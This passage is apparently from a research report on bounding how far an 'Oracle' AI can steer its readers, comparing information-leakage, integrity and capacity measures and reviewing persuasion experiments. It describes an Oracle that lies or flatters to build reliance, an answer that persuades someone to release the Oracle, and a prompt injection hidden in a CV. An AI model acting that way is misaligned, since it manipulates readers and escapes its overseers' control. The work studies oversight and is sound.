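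### What one bit can do

One bit of maximal leakage at most doubles a gain. It can make a guess with a 50% chance of being right certain, but it can raise a one-in-a-million chance only to two in a million. Raising that chance to certainty takes about twenty bits. So whether one bit is dangerous depends on the starting probability, which a system's designer usually doesn't control.

Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program publishes the password of one user chosen at random. This leaks 10 bits, which raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for an attacker who needs every password, but from 1/1,024 to certainty for an attacker who needs only one.

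Subtracting the two probabilities instead of dividing them clearly separates these attackers, since the first gains practically nothing and the second gains 0.999. But a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 both give a difference of 0.3, even though Alvim and colleagues consider the first rise far more significant.

A small enough maximal leakage limits both the ratio and the difference. Issa and colleagues prove that a maximal leakage of L bits cannot raise any probability of a correct guess by more than 1 − 2^−L, which is 6.7 percentage points at 0.1 bits. Mutual information limits only the difference, through the square-root bound that applied to tailored sales pitches.

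Suppose one customer in 20,000 pastes a random six-digit passcode into a chat that an attacker can read. The mutual information between the passcode and the chat is about 0.001 bits, so no guess about the passcode can improve by more than 1.9 percentage points on average. This bound offers little reassurance, because the attacker's chance of guessing a customer's passcode rises from one in a million to 51 in a million. The maximal leakage is 5.67 bits, which corresponds to exactly this factor of 51. No fixed multiple of the mutual information is a safe substitute, since Issa and colleagues prove that the ratio of maximal leakage to mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

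Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs. Issa and colleagues assume a designer who can tolerate complete disclosure if it is rare enough, but a figure of 51 in a million would do little to reassure the customer who pasted the passcode. Local differential privacy is a stricter measure that depends on the worst output. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that two different inputs produce the same output, and it is never smaller than the maximal leakage. In the passcode example it is infinite, because a chat that displays one customer's passcode could not have come from a customer with a different one. Some researchers consider this measure too pessimistic.

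The multiplicative bound also fails if the observer can lose. Suppose a fraudster makes £100 by approaching someone who is short of money and loses £100 by approaching anyone else. If there is a 50% chance that a person is short of money, the expected profit per approach is zero. With a clue that is right 80% of the time, the expected profit is £60, and no multiple of zero is 60. The difference between the two profits is the natural measure here, because it is what the clue is worth to the fraudster. Alvim and colleagues recommend this measure, called additive leakage, for this kind of economic question.

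Maximal leakage is difficult to estimate from experiments because, as Issa and colleagues show, the number of samples required grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest input. Collecting enough samples is manageable for a form with ten options but infeasible for inputs as varied as sentences, so a guarantee would have to come from the design of the system rather than from testing.

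### Becoming confidently wrong

The examples so far assume that the observer starts with the correct probabilities. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, drop this assumption and measure how far someone's belief moves toward the truth. If the observer gives the true value x a probability of b(x) beforehand and b′(x) afterward, the information flow is

Q = log₂ [b′(x)/b(x)].

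In their first example, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C a 1% chance each. The password is C. The attacker tries A, the system rejects it, and the attacker now considers B and C equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on reducing uncertainty implies that the attacker learned nothing. But the probability the attacker assigns to the correct password has risen from 1% to 50%, so Q is 5.64 bits. This is more than the 1.58 bits needed to specify one of three passwords, because the attacker began nearly certain of the wrong one.

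Q can also be negative. In another example, a program reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time, and the listener starts out undecided. A wrong report leaves the listener 99% sure of the wrong value and reduces their uncertainty by 0.92 bits, the same as a correct report would. But Q is +0.99 bits for a correct report and −5.64 bits for a wrong one.

This matters for an Oracle because mutual information doesn't distinguish lies from the truth. If an Oracle always gives the opposite of the right yes/no answer, its answers share just as much information with the facts as an honest Oracle's would. A reader who believes those answers are right 99% of the time loses 5.64 bits of accuracy per answer. With that level of trust, an Oracle's answers reduce the reader's accuracy on average whenever it is right less than about 85% of the time. At 85%, the mutual information is still 0.39 bits per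 answer.

The prosecutor's report also misleads the judge about some defendants. When an innocent person receives a "guilty" result, the judge's belief in their innocence falls from 70% to 50%, and Q is −0.49 bits. Over all defendants, Q averages +0.281 bits, the same as the mutual information, so the average does not show the negative values for the innocent people who are convicted.

In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010) note that the belief-based measure reduces to the standard one when the observer's beliefs are correct, so it has the same weakness that Smith's example shows. They propose combining the belief-based measure with vulnerability. The observer's beliefs may be mistaken, and their measure is the probability that the guess those beliefs make most likely is right.

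In one of their examples, a program reveals whether a secret number from 0 to 3 is in the lower or upper half. An attacker with no other information guesses the number correctly half the time. An attacker who believes a rumour that the number is even will always guess correctly if the rumour is true and never if it is false. A false rumour therefore helps the owner of the secret. But a reader who relies on an Oracle is harmed by being confidently wrong, so a low score on this measure is bad for the reader.

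To use the belief-based approach, an auditor must know the truth and what the reader believed before and after the answer, and auditors seldom know either. The approach also fails when a reader considers the truth impossible, because the distance from that belief to the truth is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by requiring beliefs to give every possibility at least a minimum probability.

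The table lists what a small value of each measure guarantees or, for the belief-based measure, what its sign shows. The measures all concern what someone learns or believes, not how far their behaviour moves from what it would be with default answers.

| Measure | Promise | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak secrecy | Leakage per use vanishes as the code gets longer | The total can grow without limit |
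| Strong secrecy | Total leakage vanishes for a message picked at random | A few messages may have no protection |
| Semantic secrecy | The eavesdropper can hardly tell any two messages apart | Rules out systems that have to reveal something |
| Mutual information | No guess improves by many percentage points on average | A rare but complete disclosure |
| Min-entropy leakage | The best guess at the whole secret improves by a small factor | Every other goal |
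| g-leakage | One specified gain grows by a small factor | Gains that nobody specified |
| Maximal leakage | Every non-negative gain grows by a small factor | Rare disclosures, and observers who can lose |
| Local differential privacy | No single output reveals much about any input | May forbid harmless and useful outputs |
| Belief-based flow | A positive value means that the listener moved toward the truth, a negative one away from it | Requires the truth and the listener's beliefs, and averages can hide errors |

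## Measuring influence instead of secrecy

An Oracle that gives every reader the same answer, like the one that recommended a single brand of phone, leaks zero bits by both mutual information and maximal leakage. Suppose a trusted source would recommend an operation to a certain kind of patient half the time, and the Oracle always recommends it. An auditor who allowed no leakage would approve this Oracle, even though it could double the number of patients who choose surgery.

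An identity known as the golden formula shows what leakage leaves out. Let U be whatever the Oracle bases its answer on, Y the answer, P_Y the overall mix of its answers and Q the mix of default answers. Then

average of D(P(Y|U)‖Q) = I(U;Y) + D(P_Y‖Q).

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GIF* while developing a method for tracking influence inside language models. The left side is how far the Oracle's answers lie from the default answers, averaged over U. The first term on the right is leakage, and the second is how far the overall mix of answers has moved. For the Oracle that always says yes, the leakage is zero and the second term is one bit.

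An Oracle with two equally likely aims might say yes 90% of the time under one and 50% of the time under the other, or 70% overall. Its average divergence from the default is 0.266 bits, of which 0.147 are leakage. A limit on leakage would miss the other 0.119 bits, nearly half of the divergence.

### From secrecy to integrity

In computer security, integrity means protecting information from improper changes, and it is a separate goal from secrecy. Kenneth Biba explained the difference in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so there is no point in keeping it secret, but military logistics would depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. The file needs strict limits on who can change it but not on who can read it, so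 a single security level doesn't suit it.

To protect secrets, military rules let a program read only from its own level or below and write only to its own level or above, so information flows upward. Biba's strict integrity rules reverse both directions so that untrustworthy data can't flow up into anything important.

Biba also considered a more flexible rule, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its own integrity level then falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Biba admitted that this works badly, because reading a single untrusted file can leave a program unable to do its job until it is restarted. A doctor under such a rule could consult an untrusted Oracle about a drug but could not then prescribe anything. To use untrusted advice, people need to measure its influence, not just forbid it.

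### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, supply such a measure. They define contamination as the information that a user can learn about untrusted inputs from the trusted inputs and outputs:

C = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input).

This is the usual formula for leakage with "secret" changed to "untrusted" and "public" to "trusted". In the paper's one-bit example, a program takes one random bit from the user and one from an attacker, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The user can't learn anything about the attacker's bit from the output alone, but can work it out by combining the output with their own bit, so the contamination is 1 bit.

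Clarkson and Schneider also measure suppression, the information that should have reached someone but didn't. A person who sees only the output of the same program learns nothing about the user's bit, so the program also suppresses 1 bit. A single output bit can have 1 bit of each because contamination measures what the attacker added and suppression measures what was lost. Either can also occur alone. Printing the attacker's bit next to the user's contaminates the output without suppressing anything, and scrambling the user's bit with random noise suppresses information without contaminating the output.

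For programs in general, suppression is the uncertainty about the correct output that remains for someone who has seen the actual output. A program that should add up ten random bits but skips the first suppresses 1 bit. One that adds all ten plus an eleventh bit that an attacker controls suppresses about 0.93 bits. The later journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), notes that suppression has no interesting counterpart in the theory of secrecy.

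No published work seems to apply these measures to an Oracle's readers, so what follows is a proposal. The trusted input is what the reader already knows, the untrusted input is what the Oracle wants, and the trusted output is the reader's decision. Contamination is the number of bits about the Oracle's wishes that show up in the decision. It is a kind of mutual information, so it is still zero for an Oracle that always says yes. Suppression handles this case better, because if yes is the right answer for half of the patients, the Oracle suppresses 1 bit per patient.

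But suppression also fails when the right answer never varies. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that should always output 42, and find that no faulty version of it suppresses anything, because nobody was uncertain about the correct output. Suppose every trusted source would tell readers never to give a caller their bank password, and the Oracle tells every reader to hand it over. Contamination and suppression are both zero. Like mutual information, suppression fails to detect an Oracle that always says the opposite of the truth. The definition also requires a single correct output for each input, whereas default answers form a distribution, a case Clarkson and Schneider leave to future work.

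### Capacity as a measure of influence

Another approach is to measure what the Oracle could do rather than what it does. The Oracle that always says yes could have said no, so if patients who hear "yes" act differently from patients who hear "no", the channel from the answer to the decision has positive capacity, regardless of how the Oracle uses it.

James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song used capacity this way in 2009 to detect attacks on computers. Some security tools mark all data from the internet as tainted and raise an alarm if it affects which instruction a program runs next. This causes false alarms, because ordinary programs often use such data to choose between a few routines. Newsome and his colleagues instead measured how much influence the attacker had. As Clarkson and Schneider explain, they defined influence as the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker could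 produce. An attacker who can choose between four routines has 2 bits of influence, and one who can write any 32-bit address has 32 bits. The researchers tested the measure on vulnerable network servers, including ones attacked by the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms, and it correctly separated real attacks from false alarms.

Capacity suits this purpose because it allows for an adversary who chooses inputs however they like, as McCamant (2008) points out about leaks in *Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems*. Researchers who study agents call the same quantity "empowerment". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes it as potential influence, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states of the world.

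Some readers of an Oracle's answers may be AI systems, whose responses are easier to measure. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, an employer instructs a language model to advance only job applicants with five years of relevant experience. One applicant with two years of irrelevant experience hides an instruction in their CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the model follows it. The researchers slightly alter the model's internal representation of each part of its input and calculate how much its output probabilities change. They estimate that 82 bits flow from the hidden instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from everything else. In their tests, the method caught nearly all such attacks, and measurements on a small model carried over to models up to 200 times larger.

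The method relies on access to the model's internals, and the bits it reports describe responses to small changes around one input. To measure influence on human readers, an experimenter would have to vary the answers and see what people do.

### From bits to changes in behaviour

Suppose that 40% of patients choose surgery after one answer and 60% after another. The capacity of this channel is only 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits, yet among a million patients, 200,000 more would choose surgery after the second answer than after the first.

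A general limit follows from Pinsker's inequality: D ≥ (2/ln 2) × TV², where D is the divergence in bits and TV is the total variation distance. Let s be the most that the choice between two answers can change the probability of any act.

1. Suppose the Oracle gives each of the two answers half the time. The readers' average behaviour then lies midway between their behaviour after one answer and after the other, at a distance of s/2 from each.
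2. The mutual information between answer and act is the average divergence from this midpoint. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at least (2/ln 2) × (s/2)² = s²/(2 ln 2).
3. The capacity C is at least as large as this mutual information, so

s ≤ √(2 ln 2 × C).

For the patients, the formula gives 20.1 percentage points, and the true shift is 20. The limit also applies to steering away from the default answers, provided the Oracle could have given those answers itself. This is because behaviour after the default answers is an average of behaviour after each of them, and behaviour after any one answer can differ from that average by at most s.

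*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates a theorem that describes capacity similarly, as the smallest worst-case divergence from a central distribution to the channel's outputs. This means readers have a central pattern of behaviour from which no answer moves them by more than C bits. That pattern may differ from what they would do after default answers.

Because the bound depends on the square root of the capacity, keeping the shift small requires a very small capacity. By this bound, the capacity must be at most 0.0072 bits per answer to hold the shift to ten percentage points, and at most 0.00007 to hold it to one point. At the lower rate, conveying a single bit would take nearly 14,000 answers. In a service with ten million readers, even a one-point shift would change the decisions of 100,000 people.

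The bound is close to exact for evenly balanced decisions but overstates the possible influence on rare ones. With a capacity of 0.00007 bits, an Oracle could succeed in only about one in 7,400 attempts to get readers to do something they would otherwise never do, while the bound allows one in a hundred.

### What useful advice survives

If a patient has no idea whether to have an operation, and both choices are equally likely to be right, the patient will choose correctly half the time. If no answer can shift the decision by more than one point, even a perfectly informed and honest Oracle can raise this to only 50.5%. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the limit suppresses almost all of the bit the patient asked for. Loosening the limit helps an honest Oracle and a manipulative one equally.

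A limit on capacity is therefore useful only for acts that the question isn't about. Newsome and his colleagues measured how much outside data influences which instruction a server runs next. They didn't try to stop that data from affecting what the server displays, since that is what servers are for. In the same way, a hospital could let the Oracle influence which drug a doctor prescribes, while keeping its influence on whether the doctor gives it access to the hospital's payment system close to zero. The Oracle could then give long, detailed answers, provided they have almost no effect on the protected act.

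For some acts, a fixed rule can guarantee a limit on the Oracle's influence. If a bank blocks every transfer above £1,000, the capacity from the Oracle's answers to larger transfers through that bank is zero, however persuasive the answers are. For other acts, someone would have to measure the influence, which can take a large experiment. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in an evenly balanced decision, with the usual standards (95% confidence and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), takes about 39,000 readers for each answer. The capacity also depends on the most persuasive answer the Oracle could give, and nobody can test every possible answer.

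### Distance from default answers

Comparing the Oracle's answers with default answers avoids penalising good advice that a trusted source would also have given. As before, if readers respond to an answer in the same way whoever wrote it, any limit on the distance between answers also applies to the distance between the resulting acts.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Suppose the Oracle's answers may diverge from the default answers by one bit, and that 1% of readers would take some act after default answers. The largest probability p that the Oracle can give this act satisfies

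p log₂(p/0.01) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/0.99) = 1,

and the solution is about 28%. Divergence is an average, so the Oracle can use nearly all of its allowance on the few default answers that lead to the act it wants.

A stricter rule caps how many times more often the Oracle may give any answer than the trusted source would. With a cap of 2, no act can become more than twice as likely, so the 1% can rise only to 2%. Letting the Oracle choose between two randomly drawn default answers, as suggested earlier, would enforce this cap. The table shows the highest probability an act can reach under different limits, calculated from the definitions.

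| Limit on the Oracle's answers | Act that one reader in a million would take | Act that 1% would take | Act that 50% would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of 1 bit | 6.8% | 28% | 100% |
| Divergence of 0.01 bits | 0.11% | 2.4% | 56% |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 51% |
| Every ratio at most 2 | 2 in a million | 2% | 100% |

A limit on total variation works well for balanced decisions, but it would allow the Oracle, in one answer out of a hundred, to say something no trusted source would ever say. That could be disastrous if the answer persuades someone to release the Oracle. The ratio cap prevents this but gives no protection when the act is already as likely as not. Imposing both limits would give the better figure in each column.

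The ratio cap also forbids every answer that the trusted source would never give, including a correct one that nobody else has thought of. If a new treatment is better than anything doctors know about, the Oracle can't recommend it. The cap is also tight for long answers. A cap of 2 on a whole 500-word answer allows an average ratio of only about 1.0014 per word, so the Oracle has to write almost exactly as the trusted source would.

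### Many answers to the same reader

Small amounts of influence can add up. If each answer has a capacity of 0.00007 bits, a hundred answers together have at most 0.007 bits, which by the formula is enough to shift one later decision by ten percentage points. This bound on the total holds only if the limit on each answer covers everything the reader takes from it, including what they remember, and continues to hold as the reader changes.

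Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies what happens if the reader comes to rely on the Oracle. In this model, a fraction ε of the reader's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. One answer can therefore move behaviour by at most ε in total variation. But the answers also change ε:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

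where η is how strongly the answer builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman compares this to a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, finds them reliable, and a year later can't find the way without them.

An evaluator who measures ε at launch may find it close to zero. If the evaluator then tests whether each later answer moves behaviour by no more than the current ε, every answer will pass, because ε is the most that any answer can move it. Oberman proves that a limit based on the value of ε at launch cannot rule out a nearly total loss of control unless the limit also accounts for how far ahead the Oracle plans.

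In a numerical example, the Oracle earns approval from its reader in each round. It can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, perhaps by flattery. The second kind earns 0.1 points less approval but closes 1% of the gap to complete reliance. Complete reliance would add one point in every round. The Oracle values each round 5% less than the one before. If the reader's reliance is reset to zero after every 15 rounds, the best policy is never to build reliance, because there isn't time for the gains to make up for the lost approval. If it is reset after every 16 rounds, there is enough time for building reliance to be worthwhile. If reliance is never reset and doesn't fade, Oberman's formulas imply that the Oracle would build it for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the reader's behaviour followed its advice.

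Resets therefore remove the incentive to build reliance if they are frequent enough. A firm cap on ε limits how much control the reader can lose from then on, but the limit is weak over long periods. If an Oracle affects 5% of behaviour in each round and the horizon is about ten rounds, Oberman's bound allows the reader to lose up to half of everything they could have achieved. Neither measure undoes past steering, so someone who sold their house on the Oracle's advice doesn't get it back when the session ends.

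For simplicity, the model leaves out readers who draw their own conclusions from an answer, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a suggested turn and picks a third route. It also leaves out changes in what readers want.

Oberman points out that an answer can build reliance while recommending what the reader would have done anyway, so a test of its immediate effect on behaviour would not detect this. Comparing the text with default answers might detect it, since flattery that a trusted source wouldn't write counts as a departure immediately. To cover later effects, the limit has to apply to the whole relationship. Caps of 2 on each of twenty answers multiply to a cap of about a million, which rules out very little. If the cap of 2 instead covers the entire conversation, every later act is limited to twice its default probability, however much the reader has come to trust the Oracle.

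### Who supplies the defaults?

MITRE's report compares a computer system that has integrity to a person who has it. Such a person behaves consistently by some standard, which may or may not be good. Limits based on default answers have the same weakness. If the trusted source always says that 90% of patients survive and never that 10% die, an Oracle that does the same is at distance zero, even if the wording persuades patients to have operations they would otherwise refuse. Whoever chooses the source decides which influence counts as steering, and a shop that runs an Oracle could take its default answers from its own sales staff.

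A panel of independent doctors would be a better source for medical questions, but it could supply only a few answers to each one. Those would be enough to show that the Oracle answers yes much more often than the doctors do, but not to enforce a ratio cap on answers the doctors would give one time in a million. A trusted language model could supply as many answers as needed, and anyone with access to it can calculate the probability it assigns to any text. But if its makers trained it on people's approval, it may also have learned to flatter them, making flattery part of the default.

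The baseline can also change. Oberman measures the reader's loss against what they could have done alone at the start, and concedes that this ability fades with disuse even if the Oracle does nothing to encourage the decline. Measuring against what the reader could do alone today would hide that loss. An experimenter could give default answers to a randomly chosen group of readers and compare them with the Oracle's readers over several years, but this works only while the first group stays away from the Oracle.

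The same problem affects the people who set the standard. Oberman notes that the institutions that would have to cap an AI's influence are made up of people who use it themselves. If the doctors on the panel also consult the Oracle, their answers may drift toward its own, and the measured distance will shrink as its influence grows.

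## Experiments on how small a message can move people

Limits on what an Oracle can say, hide or learn all rest on the premise that steering people further takes more bits. Experiments can test this premise, but most weren't designed with bits in mind, so the bit counts below are new calculations. Each is the logarithm of the number of messages the influencer could have sent, which is an upper bound on the information they controlled.

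### Defaults, rankings and rewards

A default setting carries at most one bit. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, and when the default was to donate, 82% did. With no default, 79% agreed. One bit therefore changed the share who agreed by 40 percentage points in a hypothetical decision.

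A search engine can choose between many more messages, because it decides the order of the results. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* recounts five experiments on biased rankings that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015, with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Zweig explains the design in *Watching the watchers*. Participants said which candidate they would vote for, browsed webpages through an imitation search engine, and then answered again. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. Thirty pages have about 2¹⁰⁸ possible orders, so an influencer who can pick any of them controls at most 108 bits. Each experiment used only three orders, a choice of at most 1.6 bits.

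Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased search rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Zweig objects that this figure adds up the gains from favouring each candidate in turn, although a real search engine could favour only one. Zweig also objects that it leaves out some voters who moved away from the favoured candidate.

Comparing the biased rankings with a neutral one is more informative. In a large online experiment, the first candidate gained 25% of the group when the ranking favoured her, and her opponent gained 13% when it favoured him. She gained 6% when the ranking alternated between them, so each biased ranking moved about 19% of the group relative to the alternating one. But the participants were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they knew little about. Among Indian voters just before a real election, the favoured candidate gained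 only 2–4% of the votes, and that experiment had no neutral ranking for comparison.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tried the same method on 1,137 Americans without strong views about AI, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. They report that biased rankings increased support for the favoured view by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. These percentages are relative to the number of people who already held that view, so the 25.0% for AI is a rise from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or 12.6 percentage points.

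In the same experiment, 38% of the people who saw a biased ranking noticed the bias. A limit on hidden influence would not have protected the few people who noticed the bias in an earlier experiment, and Epstein and Li add that those people moved even further than the rest.

Giving the influencer more to say does not always help. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment that added a direct-answer box to a biased page of search results. By Epstein's measure, the shift in votes rose from 44.1% to 48.7%, but with 421 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

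Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI to steer people using only the timing of rewards. A participant chose between two squares 100 times, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the AI decided which squares would pay. It had to give both squares exactly 25 rewards, but its aim was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

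1. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game.
2. The AI practised on this imitation until it found a good strategy.
3. It then played against 157 new people.

The participants chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulations, the AI tended to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice. Each participant saw 100 faces, so the AI sent at most 100 bits, and none of them was false.

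The AI's knowledge of people mattered as much as the number of bits. The strategy it learned from human data, which taught it about people in general rather than any one participant, got the imitation humans to choose the target 76% of the time. When the researchers trained it on a simple learning algorithm instead, it succeeded only 58% of the time.

In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The AI could choose only which 35 of the 350 trials showed the rare shape, which gave it at most 160 bits. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The error rate therefore rose by 0.6 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of the single bit on the organ donation form.

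The third task was a ten-round trust game. A human investor sent money to the AI, the experimenter tripled it, and the AI chose one of five proportions to send back. Ten of these choices carry at most about 23 bits. Against 209 people, the AI earned significantly more than a player who repaid at random. It repaid a lot early on to win trust, cut repayments sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. This is weaker evidence about how far messages can move people, because the repayments were also money.

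### Conversations with AI

An AI can send far more bits in a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to argue for one side of a political issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

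Some participants read a 200-word message instead. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. At five characters a word, the message carried about 1,000 bits. A strict upper bound, which would also count gibberish, is nearly five times higher. The message moved opinion by about 7 points. A conversation moved opinion 41% further than the message with GPT-4o, and 52% further with GPT-4.5.

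Later trials tested what happens when the AI has to write less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters, over 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. When the AI had to reply as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did, its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, which reduced the text in a typical conversation from about 9,600 bits to about 1,800. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to just under 10, so it kept about 70% of its influence with less than a fifth of the bits. Part of the drop may be due to the slower replies.

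The number of factual claims seems to matter more than the number of words. In the 2025 trials, instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while some psychological strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. In 2026, the shorter replies cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. At 0.30 points per claim, the effect would have fallen by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, so extra claims probably add less once there are many.

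The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But a version of Llama told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to provide information. Across all the 2025 trials, 81% of claims were accurate, so an auditor who removed every false one might leave most of the influence in place. Readers can't be relied on to notice false claims either, since in the 2026 trials the proportion of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

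Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also trained them with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. This suggests that, at least in politics, limiting what an Oracle knows about its readers would do little to protect them. However, even the models without a profile could adapt to what people said during the conversation. There could also be a few readers whom a particular message would move a great deal, since so few cases would hardly change the average.

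The 2026 trials measured a decision as well as opinions on a scale. After a conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about whether to give.

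*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises a wider AISI programme with nearly 100,000 participants, which includes the 2025 trials. In another part of the programme, 16,000 people played games in which they had an incentive to keep a secret if they thought their partner was an AI. AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. An Oracle that initially knows nothing about its reader could therefore learn a good deal by asking.

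In a third part of the study, 3,500 people used AI systems for a month. The researchers varied how strongly each system behaved like a companion, a setting that takes only a few bits to specify. Participants sought out the AI more even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to systems set to a moderate level. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit.

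### An AI that edits what people write

An AI can also influence readers by rewriting what other people say. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning. The edited posts usually took the same side as the originals, but more or less strongly. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, different models shifted posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty.

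The models' stated opinions were a poor guide to their edits, so an auditor who relied on those opinions could have been misled. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but tended to make posts more hostile to it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also recreated a feature of the social network X that uses its AI model, Grok, to explain posts. On abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to the instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Whether to include that instruction is a one-bit decision, but it affects explanations of any number of posts. Limiting the length of each explanation would not limit what the platform can do with that bit.

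To study how such biases spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a model in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If everybody starts with the same opinion, x₀, the model reduces to

new x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν],

where λ is how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, and 1 − m is how far each edit moves a post towards ν. Suppose that x₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and ν = 1, and that each edit moves a post a tenth of the way. One edit then turns 0.5 into 0.55, but opinions eventually settle at 0.64, nearly three times as far from where they began. The figures in this example are invented, and Tsirtsis and colleagues' own evidence of amplification comes from simulations on real social networks. Their experiments measured changes in texts, not in what human readers believed.

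### How much people can take in

| What the influencer controlled | Bits | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default on an organ donation form | 1 | 40 points on the choice |
| Order of 30 search results | 108 (1.6 used) | About 19 points on the vote |
| 100 smiling or sad faces | 100 | 20 points on each choice |
| Timing of 35 rare shapes | 160 | 0.6 points more errors |
| A 200-word message | About 1,000 | About 7 points of opinion |
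| A conversation with short replies | About 1,800 | About 10 points of opinion |
| A conversation with long replies | About 9,600 | About 14 points of opinion |

Across these experiments, the number of bits in a message barely predicts its effect. The outcomes are not strictly comparable, since they include both votes and ratings, and most people care more about immigration than about which square to click. This is part of the difficulty with any limit in bits, which would have to apply to all of them. Among the political messages, longer ones tended to be more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns.

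These messages are small even compared with what people can process in a short time. Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimated that people process about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types about 10 characters a second, each worth about one bit. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. At 10 bits per second, a person takes in 36,000 bits in an hour of reading, and the one bit in a default setting takes a tenth of a second.

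Zheng and Meister's own figure for reading is higher, at 28–45 bits per second, or 100,000–160,000 bits an hour. They consider some of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. At reading speed, the 9,600 bits from the more talkative AI would take four to six minutes, well within the typical conversation length of 14 minutes. According to *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), a notice from Case Western Reserve University, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding of 10 bits per second "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher rates. If some manipulation works unconsciously, that estimate may not cover it.

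These rates don't measure how far a reader can be steered. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. By this standard, someone who reads for an hour and then answers yes or no has produced at most one bit. Reading speed limits how many facts an Oracle can teach, but it doesn't limit which answer the reader gives.

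### The missing experiment

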